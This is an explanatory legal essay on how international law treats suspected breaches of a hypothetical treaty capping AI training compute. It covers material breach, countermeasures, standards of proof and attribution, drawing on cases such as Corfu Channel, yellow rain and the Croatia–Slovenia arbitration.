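# Legal Thresholds for Treaty Breach: Material Breach, Militarily Significant Violation and Proportionate Countermeasures, Applied to Limits on AI Training Compute

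## The legal questions a suspected treaty violation raises

When one state violates a treaty, international law may give the other parties the right to protest, to withhold something they owe in return, or to end the treaty. Their options depend partly on three tests: material breach, military significance and proportionality. The three tests come up together mostly in arms control, which some researchers now want to extend to artificial intelligence (AI) through treaties limiting the computation used to build AI systems.

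Suppose a dozen states have promised by treaty that nobody on their territory will train an AI system with more than 10^24 arithmetic operations. One of them, State A, has a data centre that it never declared. State B, another party, learns from satellite images, electricity records and an informant that about 4,000 top-grade AI chips ran there around the clock for 20 days. If the chips were training a single system, they probably went well past the limit. State A replies that the chips were serving customers. State B's government now has to decide what to do, almost certainly without a court ruling.

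### What a compute cap limits

A modern AI system is a very large mathematical function with hundreds of billions or trillions of adjustable numbers, called weights. A training run sets these weights. Computers process enormous amounts of text or other data, measure how far the function's output is from what it should be, and adjust the weights slightly to reduce the error, repeating this for weeks or months. Using the finished system to answer questions is a separate activity called inference, which normally leaves the weights unchanged.

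A floating-point operation (FLOP) is one addition or multiplication of two numbers with fractional parts. Total FLOP measures the size of a training run, while chip speed is given in FLOP per second. AI chips are specialised processors that do huge numbers of these operations in parallel. Analysts commonly use NVIDIA's H100, rated at 990 trillion operations per second at 16-bit precision, as the reference chip, and they add up mixed stocks of chips as "H100-equivalents".

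A compute cap is an agreed ceiling on the FLOP that may go into training one AI system, usually backed by limits on the chips a party may keep outside monitored sites. The 10^24 figure in the example comes from *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), which contains an agreement drafted for the technical governance team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on AI risk. The MIRI draft would hold off the building of AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, partly by prohibiting training runs above that ceiling. The team chose to regulate chips and FLOP because frontier AI development needs thousands of expensive, specialised chips, which outsiders can look for.

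State B can therefore calculate that 4,000 H100-equivalents running at their rated speed for 20 days perform about 6.8 × 10^24 operations. Chips seldom reach that speed. Scher and colleagues assume 50% utilisation in their cost estimates, which would put the total at 3.4 × 10^24. That is more than three times the ceiling and not far below the roughly 4 × 10^24 they give for DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025. But if only a tenth of the rated capacity went into training, with the rest idle or used for inference, the total is about 6.8 × 10^23, and State A has kept below the ceiling. The chip count and duration visible from outside the building are consistent with both cases.

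### Four questions, in order

State B has to answer four questions. Did a training run above 10^24 FLOP take place? If so, is State A responsible for it? If it is, how serious is the violation? And what may State B do in response?

The order of these questions matters because each answer limits the next. Suppose State B starts with the last question and, on suspicion alone, shuts inspectors out of its own data centres. If the suspect chips turn out to have been doing inference, State B is the only state that has broken the inspection rules.

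The parties to the treaty are states, but a company may have done the training, so responsibility has to be considered separately. Whether the company's conduct counts against State A depends on the ties between them and on what State A promised. State A promised that nobody on its territory would train oversized systems, so its failure to stop the company may be a breach even if no official knew about the training. If it had promised only not to train such systems itself, it could argue that it was not responsible for a private company's training run.

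The seriousness of a violation depends on more than how far a training run exceeds the limit. Runs of 1.1 × 10^24 and 3.4 × 10^24 FLOP break the same rule by very different margins, and the undeclared data centre may break a separate rule. State B may find the data centre violation much easier to prove, since chips in a building leave more evidence than the software that ran on them. It would then have to decide how strongly it can respond to the violation it can prove while still suspecting the larger one.

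### Obligation, breach and who decides

Under Article 2 of the United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969), a treaty is a written agreement between states that is governed by international law. A document titled "compact" or "memorandum" can be a treaty if the states meant to bind themselves in law. A treaty obligation is a specific duty in such an agreement, and it binds the states that have consented to the treaty once it is in force for them. The United States signed the Vienna Convention but never ratified it. It accepts many of the convention's rules as customary law, which arises from what states generally do in the belief that the law requires it, so the convention is the usual starting point even for agreements with the United States.

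A breach is conduct that falls short of what the obligation requires. Neither bad intent nor damage is generally necessary, unless the obligation itself makes it so. If State A's engineers miscounted and trained a system with 1.01 × 10^24 FLOP, the run broke the cap, though few governments would want to make much of it. Conduct that the treaty allows is not a breach, even if it troubles a treaty partner. The MIRI draft would prohibit new training above the ceiling, so a state that already had a model the size of DeepSeek-R1 when the agreement took effect would not be in breach for having trained it.

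A breach also does not cancel the treaty. State B still owes State A everything it promised until it can invoke a rule that releases it or temporarily excuses it. Most of the law on responding to cheating consists of such rules.

When companies dispute a contract, a judge decides whether a rule of that kind applies. Between states, there is usually no court with jurisdiction, the legal power to hear the case. The International Court of Justice, the main court of the United Nations, can rule only if both states have consented, whether for that one case, through a clause in the treaty, or by a general declaration made in advance. The United States withdrew its general declaration in the 1980s, and China has none. The nuclear treaties between Washington and Moscow sent disputes to joint commissions, where either side could block a finding against itself.

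Each state initially judges the other's conduct for itself. State B can act on its own assessment of the evidence and needs no one's permission to make that assessment, but the assessment is provisional. If it later emerges that the chips were serving customers all along, State B had no legal ground for its response, even if its mistake was honest. It would have to resume performing its treaty obligations and repair the harm it caused. State A also judges State B's response for itself, and may claim a right to respond in turn if it considers that response unlawful.

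The dispute may never be judged, because that requires a forum both states accept. This is a weakness, and it is why the quality of the evidence matters so much. Without a court, State B has to persuade the other ten parties, who will decide whether to join its response, stay out of it or treat State B as the one in the wrong.

### Three tests with three different jobs

*Material breach* is a test in the law of treaties for whether a treaty partner may suspend its obligations, which is reversible, or terminate them. Under Article 60 of the Vienna Convention, a breach is material if it is an unjustified repudiation of the treaty or violates a provision essential to the treaty's object or purpose, meaning what the treaty exists to achieve. This requirement keeps a minor violation from ending a whole treaty, whereas some older writers held that any breach, however small, freed the other side.

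The test of *military significance* comes from American politics. The president needs the consent of two-thirds of the Senate to ratify a treaty, and senators wanted to know whether the United States would catch a cheater in time. Officials answered with a standard they called effective verification, under which the United States should be able to detect a militarily significant violation early enough to respond and deny the cheater the benefit. A violation is militarily significant if it is large enough to change the military balance or threaten American security. This standard let an administration admit that small violations might escape notice and still recommend the treaty. The test also shaped American policy once treaties were in force, but it is not a rule of international law. A violation with no military significance is still unlawful, and an American finding that a violation is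 significant gives the United States no additional legal rights.

*Proportionality* limits countermeasures. A countermeasure is a normally unlawful act, short of force, that is legally excused because it responds to another state's earlier breach and aims to end it. For instance, State B might withhold data that it owes State A under a different agreement. The response must be commensurate with State B's injury, taking into account the gravity of the breach and the rights at stake. The treaty stays in force throughout, and State B must end the countermeasure once State A complies.

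The three tests can give different results on the same facts. If State A's oversized run produced nothing better than a weather model, the violation might still be material, since the ceiling is central to the treaty, but it would not be militarily significant. A militarily significant change can also occur without a violation. Scher and colleagues cite a historical trend in which the FLOP needed to reach a given level of AI capability falls threefold each year. If that continued for two years after signature, a lawful run of 9 × 10^23 FLOP would achieve what had taken 8.1 × 10^24 at the start. That might well alter the military balance, and State B would have no breach of the cap to invoke. Partly for this reason, the MIRI draft would also restrict research into better training methods. A breach that is too minor to be material can still justify countermeasures, provided they are correspondingly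 small.

### Where compute agreements stand

The compute caps under discussion are proposals. As of 30 November 2026, public reporting shows no binding international limit on training compute in force and no sign that the United States and China are negotiating one. Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for their proposed agreement does not exist, and they suggest starting with transparency and confidence-building measures.

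The closest thing to such a start is a bilateral channel between the US and China. In September 2026 the two governments agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" ("super intelligence" is the current American term for AI). The White House said it would meet by November, according to Berkowitz (2026), *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. The Chinese foreign ministry's account, in Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*, also includes a communication channel for AI-related incidents. Neither the dialogue nor the channel limits what anyone may train. Analysts in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* expected at most a mechanism for notifying incidents. One of them, Paul Triolo, noted that both governments would first need domestic rules that make companies report incidents, and would then have to agree on how bad an incident must be before one government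 tells the other. That threshold is much easier to set than one for a compute cap, because a government that misjudges it loses little.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed, when they met in Shenzhen on 19 November, that humans should always be involved in major military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Under Article 7 of the Vienna Convention, heads of state can commit their countries to a treaty without special authorisation. But the convention defines a treaty as a written agreement, and Bessent gave only a spoken description on television. Under Article 3, an unwritten agreement can still have legal force if the two sides meant it to. Even then, a state that suspected a violation would struggle to establish whether one had occurred. Neither government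 has explained how anyone would monitor compliance, as TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out, and they have yet to decide which operations count as major.

Washington's broader position leaves little room for a cap. At the same summit, Trump opposed any "globalist" regulation and anything else that might control or restrain AI, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *Трамп на саміті АТЕС виступив проти глобального регулювання ШІ*. A White House official had already said that the United States would press G20 countries not to create new AI oversight bodies, Stan (2026) reported in *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything to govern*. Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December.

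Others are slowly moving the opposite way. Britain wants the G20 to sign a "Manchester Compact" on AI at a summit in November 2027, according to the Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026). The four proposed guardrails, listed in the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), cover human control, openness about risks, independent checks and public benefit, but do not limit compute. The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, has so far only asked states to begin discussing a common framework for AI risk, according to dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework*.

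A government could also cap its own companies' compute without waiting for a treaty. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* includes limits on American labs' compute among its options and argues that the United States could regulate without necessarily needing an agreement with China. Such a cap might slow the labs as much as an agreed one, but the United States would have no obligation to any other state to keep it. If Washington lifted the cap the following month, Beijing would have no breach to complain of.

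## Establishing that a breach happened and who is responsible

State B knows that 4,000 chips ran for 20 days but only suspects that they trained a prohibited system. Suspicion alone does not entitle it to suspend its obligations or take countermeasures, because both require an actual breach.

Much of the law on countermeasures comes from the Articles on State Responsibility, which the International Law Commission, a United Nations body of legal experts, completed in 2001. Under Article 49, an injured state may take countermeasures only against a state that is responsible for an unlawful act. Chatham House, a British research institute, says lawyers generally regard this article as customary law. The commission's commentary on the article, reprinted in *Countermeasures*, treats the test as objective, so a state that acts on its own assessment "does so at its own risk" and may be responsible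 for unlawful conduct if it is wrong. The International Court of Justice also required a prior wrongful act in its Gabčíkovo-Nagymaros judgment, on a dispute over dams on the Danube.

An honest mistake would not excuse State B if the chips turned out to have been serving customers. State A would then be the injured state and could perhaps take countermeasures of its own.

### How courts weigh proof

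Past judgments are the best guide to what evidence would be sufficient, though a court may never hear this dispute. The International Court of Justice has no single standard of proof. In a Lund University thesis, Bills contrasts the "conclusive" or "fully conclusive" proof that the court requires for grave allegations with the more flexible standard it applies elsewhere.

The leading case on secret conduct is the International Court of Justice's *The Corfu Channel Case* (1949). In October 1946 mines damaged two British warships in Albanian waters, and three weeks later British minesweepers found a newly laid minefield there. Britain's main theory was that two Yugoslav warships had laid the mines with Albania's collusion. Its chief witness, a naval officer named Kovacic, said he had seen mines being loaded onto two Yugoslav vessels in port a few days before the explosions. The court found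 this insufficient because Kovacic had not seen anyone lay the mines and other parts of his account were hearsay. The judges wrote that so grave a charge needed "a degree of certainty that has not been reached here".

Britain also argued that Albania must have known about the minefield, whoever laid it. The court refused to presume this merely because Albania controlled the waters. But that control kept Britain from getting direct proof, so the court let Britain rely more freely on circumstantial evidence, provided the inferences left "no room for reasonable doubt".

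Two sets of facts met that test. Albania had been watching the channel closely, and its gunners had fired towards British cruisers that May. Yet when its government learned of the minefield, it complained about the British ships, did not criticise whoever had laid the mines, and opened no inquiry. The court's experts estimated that the laying had taken at least two hours, with the nearest mine 500 metres from the shore. They sent a blacked-out boat past an Albanian lookout post on a moonless night, and observers saw and heard it. The court concluded that Albania had known about the mines, and held it responsible for failing to warn shipping.

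The court was stricter in the Bosnian Genocide case, in which Bosnia accused Serbia of committing genocide during the war of 1992–95. It required fully conclusive evidence both that genocide had happened and that Serbia was responsible. Serbia had handed over defence council records with passages blacked out, and Bosnia wanted the judges to draw inferences from them. The court did not order Serbia to produce the full records, and it did not treat the gaps as proof. In *Application of the Convention on the Prevention and Punishment of the Crime of Genocide* (2007), the court found that Bosnian Serb forces had committed genocide at Srebrenica. It found that Serbia had not committed genocide but had violated its duty to prevent it.

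Both claimants failed on the more serious charge and won on a narrower one. State B should plan for the same result. It will struggle to prove that State A's government deliberately trained a prohibited system, and may do better arguing that the government let someone else train one.

One clause of the MIRI draft could make the graver charge even harder to prove. Scher and colleagues would have parties assume that unauthorised AI development above the limits aims at superintelligence, which they define as AI able to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. This would settle the purpose of a run, but the accuser would still have to prove that the run took place. The accusation would also change from exceeding a compute limit to pursuing AI that could kill everyone, for which a court might well demand fully conclusive proof.

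### What satellites, power records and informants can prove

At 50% utilisation, State B has to show that at least 29% of the chips' 3.4 × 10^24 operations went into a single system.

Satellite images can help show that the building exists, when it went up and roughly how much cooling it has. Electricity records indicate that the chips were busy, but neither source reveals what they were computing. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, judge that using power consumption to distinguish training from other work is likely to be difficult when a well-resourced state is trying to hide it. They also warn that several sites of around 5,000 chips could share one large training run, so State B cannot assume that the chips it has found did all the training.

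They are more hopeful about whistleblowers and interviews. Kovacic's testimony suggests that State B should ask what its informant can prove. Someone who installed the racks can prove that the chips were there, while an engineer who worked on the run and kept its logs can testify about the training itself. Power records and purchase dates that match the logs would start to form what the Corfu judges called "a series of facts linked together and leading logically to a single conclusion". Without such a witness, State B has at least two plausible conclusions, including an innocent one.

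If State A is innocent, it can use the same arithmetic to defend itself. Scher and Thiergart describe "compute accounting", in which a data centre keeps a register of its chips' work and shows that the remaining chip-hours are too few for a violation. If State A can document that more than 71% of the operations served customers, the remainder falls below the cap. Inspectors could check part of the register by re-running some of the recorded work in a data centre that both sides trust, though no such facility exists yet.

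The undeclared building is a simpler case. The MIRI draft would ban clusters of more than 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored facilities. Under such a rule, 4,000 undeclared chips are a violation whatever they were computing, and satellite images and delivery records might be enough to prove it.

### When a company's training run counts against its state

Suppose State B does prove that the oversized run happened, and a company carried it out. The basic principle in the International Law Commission's (2007) commentary on its 2001 articles is that a state is responsible for its own organs, including ministries, armies, courts and local councils, even if officials disobeyed orders or the work was commercial. If a provincial government's computing centre trained the system, State A is responsible even if the national government had forbidden it. A state is also responsible for private bodies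 when they use public powers that its law has given them. For example, State A would be responsible for a contractor that certifies data centres for its chip register, but only for the contractor's certification work.

An ordinary AI company has no governmental powers, but its conduct counts as State A's if the government instructed, directed or controlled it in that particular conduct. Ownership is not enough. After the Iranian revolution, the Iran-United States Claims Tribunal did not attribute a state-owned oil company's seizure of property to Iran, because nothing proved that Iran had used its ownership to direct the seizure. In other cases, tribunals did attribute a company's conduct to a state where there was evidence that the state had used its control to get a particular result. State B would therefore look for a ministry's order, a contract specifying the system, or a vote by government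 directors to approve the run. A general subsidy for AI research would prove little.

Purely private conduct does not count as the state's, but the state may be responsible for failing to prevent it. In the commission's example, private individuals seize an embassy, and the host state is not responsible for the seizure itself but is responsible if it fails to protect the embassy or regain control of it. A state can also make private conduct its own by adopting it afterwards, as Iran did when it endorsed the militants who had taken over the American embassy in 1979. State A would risk doing the same with the company's run if it publicly defended the run and moved the finished model into its ministries.

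The MIRI draft avoids much of this difficulty. Article IV would bar each party from conducting training runs above the cap and from permitting any entity within its jurisdiction to conduct them, so State B would not have to show that the company was acting for the government.

State A can still argue that it cannot "permit" something it knows nothing about, and after Corfu Channel State B cannot prove knowledge just by showing that the building is on State A's territory. Electricity use would not help much at this scale either. At 700 watts each, 4,000 H100s draw 2.8 megawatts, perhaps 5 with servers and cooling, and a grid operator might take that for an ordinary factory. Import papers for the chips would be better evidence. State A's own duties would also help State B, because the draft expects parties to locate the chips in their territory and the government would have to explain how it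 missed 4,000 of them.

Article I of the draft goes further and provides that each party "prohibits and prevents" the development of superintelligence. This wording could mean that any oversized run is a breach, however hard the government tried to stop it, or it could require only reasonable efforts, which is how the International Court of Justice read the duty to prevent genocide. The court found Serbia in breach because it had influence over the Bosnian Serb forces, knew of the danger and did nothing. On the second reading, a government that licensed data centres, inspected them and prosecuted offenders might not be in breach, even though the run took place.

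### Grades of certainty in American compliance reports

The United States has long accused treaty partners of violations without going to court. Its governments report to Congress on other states' compliance and separate findings of violation from weaker charges such as "probable" or "likely" violation. When the Senate approved the START nuclear arms treaty in 1992, it asked the president for a list of both, with an assessment of their military significance. According to Hafemeister's *Presidential Report to the Congress*, the resulting report listed six Soviet violations of the INF Treaty on intermediate-range missiles and one probable violation.

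A "probable" violation can reflect doubt about the facts or about whether they amount to a breach. In the INF case, it was mostly clear that the Soviet Union had transferred SS-23 missiles to three allies and had not declared them. The doubt was largely about whether this broke the treaty, since Moscow maintained that the transfers came before the treaty entered into force. With nuclear testing, the doubt was about the facts. The Threshold Test Ban Treaty clearly capped underground tests at 150 kilotons, but American officials estimated the size of Soviet tests from seismic waves, correcting for differences in rock between the test sites in Nevada and Kazakhstan.

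In 1987 the United States used too small a correction when estimating the size of Soviet nuclear tests, which made them look bigger than they were. Six American agencies split three to three on whether the Soviet Union had probably violated the treaty, and President Reagan broke the tie by charging it with a "likely" violation. The following year, American measurements at the Soviet site showed that the correction was wrong, and President George H. W. Bush withdrew the charge in 1990. Hafemeister, the State Department's technical lead on testing at the time, believes that politics influenced the decision. The charge eased the pressure on Washington to join Mikhail Gorbachev's call for a complete test ban.

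State B's 50% utilisation figure is the same kind of correction. If the true figure is 14%, no run at that site could have reached the cap.

These grades have political uses and let a government raise a concern without overstating it, but they have no legal force. A finding of a "probable" violation does not entitle the United States to suspend any of its obligations unless the violation occurred.

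### Yellow rain

Grading the evidence for violations carefully does not help if a weak case gets the top grade. In September 1981 Secretary of State Alexander Haig announced that the United States had physical evidence of toxin warfare in Southeast Asia. Hmong refugees from Laos had described aircraft releasing a yellow substance that fell like rain, after which people sickened and died. An American laboratory had found trichothecenes, poisons made by fungi, on a leaf and stem from Cambodia. The United States accused the Soviet Union of supplying the toxins, in violation of the 1925 Geneva Protocol and the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention. In 1982 the State Department attributed more than 10,000 deaths in Laos, Cambodia and Afghanistan to chemical and toxin attacks. The 1984 compliance report to Congress treated the charge as an established violation.

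Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist, Thomas Seeley, a bee specialist, and their colleagues then examined the yellow spots and found that they were mostly pollen whose protein had been digested. They concluded that the yellow rain was the excrement of wild honeybees, which leave their nests in large numbers and defecate in flight. The team was caught in a shower of it on a field trip to Thailand in 1984. The US Army's own laboratory tested many samples without confirming the toxins, and American investigators who went back to the refugees found that some of the testimony was hearsay or otherwise unreliable.

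The United States has never formally withdrawn the accusation, and a few researchers still think that some kind of chemical attack took place. The toxin charge has little support left. It rested on a handful of laboratory results that others could not reproduce, and on witnesses whose accounts had not been properly checked.

The Soviet Union was violating the Biological Weapons Convention throughout this period, through a secret weapons programme that Boris Yeltsin acknowledged in 1992, but this did not strengthen the yellow rain evidence. The United States had not suspended either treaty over yellow rain, so its error damaged its credibility but did not make it responsible for an unlawful response.

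### What State B can do while the facts are unsettled

State B can begin by asking for an explanation. In the Corfu Channel case, the court held that a state may have to account for an unlawful act on its territory and cannot simply plead ignorance. It may have to describe what it has done to find out what happened. A refusal to explain would not prove State B's case or shift the burden of proof, but others could draw an inference from it along with other facts, as the court did from Albania's silence about the mines.

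A request for clarification, for which the MIRI draft sets a timetable, would also make it harder for State A to claim ignorance later. Under the draft, a party that discovers an oversized run must report it and halt it if it is still going. If State B hands over its evidence and State A confirms the run but lets it continue, State A is in breach through its own conduct, regardless of who owns the chips.

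State B could also ask for an inspection. Under the MIRI draft, an inspection needs the approval of an executive council whose initial members are the United States and China. The council decides by consensus, so it seems either country could block an inspection of its own data centres.

Meanwhile, State B may do anything unfriendly that breaks no obligation, which lawyers call retorsion. It can publish its evidence, cut back diplomatic contacts or end voluntary aid without proving a breach. It can also stop selling chips to State A, unless it has promised in a trade agreement to keep that market open. If it has, it needs a legal excuse for the embargo and must prove that the breach happened.

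## Deciding whether the breach is material under the Vienna Convention

The hidden data centre is the breach that State B can most easily prove. To suspend its own treaty obligations in response, State B must show that this breach is material. Article 60(3) defines a material breach as either "a repudiation of the treaty not sanctioned by the present Convention" or the violation of a provision "essential to the accomplishment of the object or purpose ...".

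The definition covers only breaches of the treaty that the injured state wants to suspend or end. In the Gabčíkovo-Nagymaros case, Hungary tried to justify ending a 1977 treaty on the Danube dams partly by pointing to Czechoslovakia's breaches of other rules. The International Court of Justice held that only a material breach of the 1977 treaty itself could be a ground for ending it. If State A were cheating on a fisheries agreement, that might justify countermeasures, but it would not give State B grounds to suspend the compute treaty.

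### Repudiation

A state repudiates a treaty when it rejects its obligations under the treaty as a whole. Repudiation is a material breach only if it is "not sanctioned" by the convention, which leaves room for lawful exits. If a treaty allows withdrawal on a year's notice, a party that gives notice and keeps performing for the year has not repudiated it. A party does repudiate the treaty if it announces that it has no further obligations, without a ground that the convention recognises.

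Repudiation does not end the treaty by itself. *Second report on the law of treaties* (Waldock, 1963) includes repudiation in its definition of material breach. Waldock put it there partly to make clear that a state cannot escape a treaty just by renouncing it. As the International Law Commission's special rapporteur on treaties, he drafted articles for the other members to debate.

A state that cheats in secret usually claims to be complying, so State B would have to argue that State A's conduct amounts to repudiation whatever its officials say, which is hard to prove. State B may run the greater risk. If it declares the treaty terminated over a breach that turns out not to be material, that declaration is itself a repudiation with no legal ground, and State A can invoke it as a material breach.

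### Finding the essential provisions

Most arguments about material breach are therefore about whether a state has violated an essential provision. Waldock's predecessor as rapporteur, Sir Gerald Fitzmaurice, had proposed a stricter rule, under which only a "fundamental breach" would let a state end a treaty. Such a breach had to go to the root of the relationship and come close to denying the obligation. It also had to destroy the treaty's value for the other party, defeat its purposes, or leave no reason to trust the violator in future. Fitzmaurice feared, with some reason, that states would use breaches as pretexts. Waldock found that most states that denounced treaties over a violation had already decided to leave for other reasons.

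Waldock shared the worry but thought "fundamental" set the bar too high, because readers might take it to cover only provisions "directly touching the central purposes of the treaty". His counterexample was a clause sending disputes about a treaty to compulsory arbitration. Such a clause is ancillary to the main bargain, but a government might have refused to sign without it.

The International Law Commission's *Draft Articles on the Law of Treaties with commentaries* (1966) contains the same reasoning in the commentary on draft Article 57, which became Article 60. The commission preferred the word "material" because an ancillary provision may have been "very material in inducing" a party to join. It also took the definition to cover provisions essential to "any object or purpose" of the treaty, so a treaty with several aims may have more essential provisions than a treaty with one.

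To identify a treaty's essential provisions, a lawyer first works out its object and purpose from the text, preamble and context. In an invented treaty between two states, C and D, each promises to deploy no more than 1,000 nuclear warheads. The aim, stated in the preamble, is to ensure that neither can win a war by striking first. Each state must also declare twice a year where its warheads are, admit the other's inspectors at short notice, and send all treaty correspondence in both states' languages.

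The lawyer can then ask of each provision whether the treaty could still achieve its aim if both states were free to ignore it. The treaty could not achieve its aim without the limit of 1,000, but it could without the language rule, since the only effect would be that the two foreign ministries needed more translators.

Another clue may be the treaty's rules on reservations, which are statements by which a joining state excludes or alters a provision for itself. If C and D had barred reservations to the inspection article, they presumably thought the treaty would not work without it. Waldock wanted to use these rules, and they are still useful evidence of what the parties considered essential, although the commission's final definition does not mention them.

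The two sides may also disagree about what they bargained for. Waldock quoted a nineteenth-century writer, W. E. Hall, who pointed out that any promise in a treaty may have been given in return for some concession, and that one party cannot decide what is essential to the other. Hall proposed looking at the treaty's main object. Article 60(3) takes a similar approach, so D cannot make the language rule essential just by explaining how much its foreign minister cared about it. But the commission's remark about inducement gives D an argument if the negotiating record shows that D made a provision a condition of signing.

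### Inspection and declaration duties

Inspections and declarations are ancillary in Waldock's sense, since they remove no warheads. But they are D's only way to find out whether C is keeping to the limit of 1,000 warheads, and D would probably not have signed without them. C would therefore violate an essential provision by permanently shutting out inspectors, even if it had exactly 1,000 warheads. D would not have to prove that C had more, and without inspections it would have no way to count them.

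For State B, the most useful consequence of the commission's choice of word is that concealment can be a material breach in its own right.

However, verification duties also lead to frequent small violations. C might submit its declaration two days late or give the wrong number for a building. A guard might keep the inspectors waiting at a gate for six hours because nobody told him they were coming. If any violation of an essential provision is material, D could end a nuclear treaty over that delay.

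D's lawyers could avoid that result by dividing the inspection article into smaller parts. They might treat the right of access as essential and the six-hour rule as a detail, since Article 60 does not specify how large a "provision" is. This argument does not help with a numerical limit, because the limit is one short sentence and a state either exceeds it or does not.

### Whether the size of the violation matters

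On a literal reading, Article 60(3) makes even a tiny violation of a central rule material, because "essential" describes the provision and the definition doesn't mention the gravity of the violation. The drafting history supports this reading. Waldock's 1963 version required a "substantial" breach, one that amounted to setting the provision aside. The commission's 1966 text contains no such requirement, and the governments that negotiated the convention kept its definition almost word for word. Lawyers often infer from such a deletion that the drafters did not want the condition.

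But the commission's members also recorded their unanimous view that only breaches "of a serious character" should count. They may have been explaining the definition, on the reasoning that a breach is serious because the provision is essential, or describing a separate condition they thought they had included, so both sides can quote the paragraph.

Those who think gravity matters can also cite an earlier arbitration between Peru and Chile over the provinces of Tacna and Arica. The two states had agreed to let a vote decide who would keep the territory. Peru argued that Chile's abuses in administering it had prevented the vote and released Peru from the agreement. The arbitrator, US President Calvin Coolidge, ruled that only conditions serious enough to "frustrate the purpose of the agreement" could release Peru, and he did not find them. The commission thought he was assuming that only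 a "fundamental" breach would suffice. But the award was decades older than the convention, and the commission had deliberately avoided the word "fundamental".

The American Law Institute's 1987 Restatement of American foreign relations law also requires the violation to be serious. It counts only a "significant" violation of an essential provision as a material breach, which would settle the case of the guard at the gate. But the institute is a private body of judges, lawyers and academics, and its definition adds a word that the convention lacks.

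If a breach did not have to be grave, a state could leave a whole treaty over a fault that harmed nobody, which is the pretext that worried Fitzmaurice. But a "significant" threshold lets a state cheat in small steps and argue about each one. D might tolerate ten violations that are each too small to count and then find that C has 1,100 warheads.

The definition of material breach can also stay broad while the response is limited. An injured state can choose to suspend part of a treaty. In their commentary on Article 60, Bruno Simma and Christian Tams argue that proportionality is a general principle of law that should guide such choices. D might then answer a late declaration by delaying its own, but could not end the treaty. M. M. Gomaa, who wrote a book on suspending and terminating treaties for breach, thinks Article 60 already contains all the proportionality it needs. If he is right,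 a broad definition leaves the violator with less protection.

### The Namibia opinion

The International Court of Justice applied the definition in its 1971 advisory opinion on Namibia, before the convention had entered into force. After the First World War, the League of Nations had given South Africa a mandate to govern the territory, then called South West Africa, for the good of its inhabitants, and required it to report on how it did so. Once the League dissolved, South Africa stopped reporting, refused United Nations supervision and extended apartheid to the territory. In 1966 the UN General Assembly ended the mandate, declaring that South Africa had disavowed it.

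The court treated Article 60 as largely a statement of existing customary law and found that the Assembly's resolution described both kinds of material breach. It held that the Assembly had exercised a right to end a relationship over a "deliberate and persistent violation" of obligations that "destroys the very object and purpose of that relationship". Some judges doubted that South Africa had repudiated the mandate.

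Lawyers who argue that a material breach must be grave rely on those phrases. The phrases describe a very grave breach, but South Africa had been committing one for nearly twenty years, so the court did not need to decide whether a less serious breach would have been enough. A literal reading of Article 60(3) would have led to the same result.

### Croatia and Slovenia

An arbitral tribunal had to decide whether a breach was material in 2016, in a dispute between Croatia and Slovenia. After Yugoslavia broke up, the two countries failed for years to agree on their land and sea borders. Slovenia joined the European Union in 2004 and later held up Croatia's application to join because of the dispute. In November 2009 the two countries signed an agreement to let five arbitrators settle it. Slovenia lifted its objections, and Croatia became a member in July 2013.

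The arbitrators heard the case in June 2014 and began to deliberate in private. Slovenia had appointed one of them, Jernej Sekolec. According to the Permanent Court of Arbitration's *Partial Award* (2016), he spoke by telephone at least twice, in November 2014 and January 2015, with Simona Drenik, one of Slovenia's two agents in the case. He told her which way his colleagues were leaning, and they discussed how he might persuade another arbitrator, the same Bruno Simma, at a private dinner. She also offered to prepare material that he could present as his own, and suggested creating the files on his computer so that he would appear as the author.

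Croatia became suspicious in April 2015, when, by its account, Slovenia's foreign minister said on television that he had "unofficial information" about the outcome. Slovenia replied that it had no informal channel to the tribunal. On 22 July a Croatian and a Serbian newspaper published recordings of the calls, without explaining who had intercepted them.

Sekolec and Drenik resigned within days, as did the arbitrator Croatia had appointed. On 30 July Croatia notified Slovenia that it was ending the agreement for material breach and would stop applying it that day. It accused Slovenia of violating Article 6, which covered the agreed procedure and its confidentiality, and Article 10, which required both sides to avoid jeopardising the tribunal's work. Croatia argued that nobody could separate the proper evidence from the material Drenik had slipped in, so no award could be fair. It later added,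 briefly, that Slovenia's conduct was also a repudiation.

Slovenia apologised and accepted that the calls had violated the agreed procedure, but denied that the breach was material. It argued that a material breach had to make the treaty's purpose impossible to achieve, citing the Namibia opinion and the International Court of Justice's 1986 judgment in Nicaragua's case against the United States. It also argued that only "a gross infringement of an essential provision" would qualify, citing a 1970 article by Simma, a member of the tribunal. It cited his commentary with Tams to argue that not every breach is material. Slovenia added that Croatia had already received its benefit from the agreement, EU membership, and could not return it.

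Croatia refused to attend the hearing. On 30 June 2016 the tribunal, with two new members, unanimously rejected Croatia's termination of the agreement. The arbitrators agreed that Slovenia had violated it, and described Sekolec and Drenik as acting "in blatant violation" of the rules. But the tribunal held that termination is justified "only if the breach defeats the object and purpose of the treaty", according to the Permanent Court of Arbitration's *Tribunal Issues Partial Award* (2016), a summary by the tribunal's registry.

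The arbitrators therefore asked whether the arbitration could still produce an impartial decision. They reviewed their records and found two documents from Sekolec. One was a set of notes on the border around the Dragonja river, which he had shared with his colleagues. The other listed Slovenian evidence for a different sector and had gone only to the registry, whose staff were independently preparing an index of more than 142 pages. Every fact and argument in the two documents was already in the parties' pleadings.

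The tribunal sent both documents to the two governments and disregarded the deliberation notes of the two arbitrators who had resigned. It also offered to consider reopening the hearing and committed to re-examining the whole case. Given these steps, it concluded that Slovenia's breaches had not defeated the agreement's object and purpose. It said it would have ended the proceedings if it had any doubt that they could still settle the dispute as the parties had intended.

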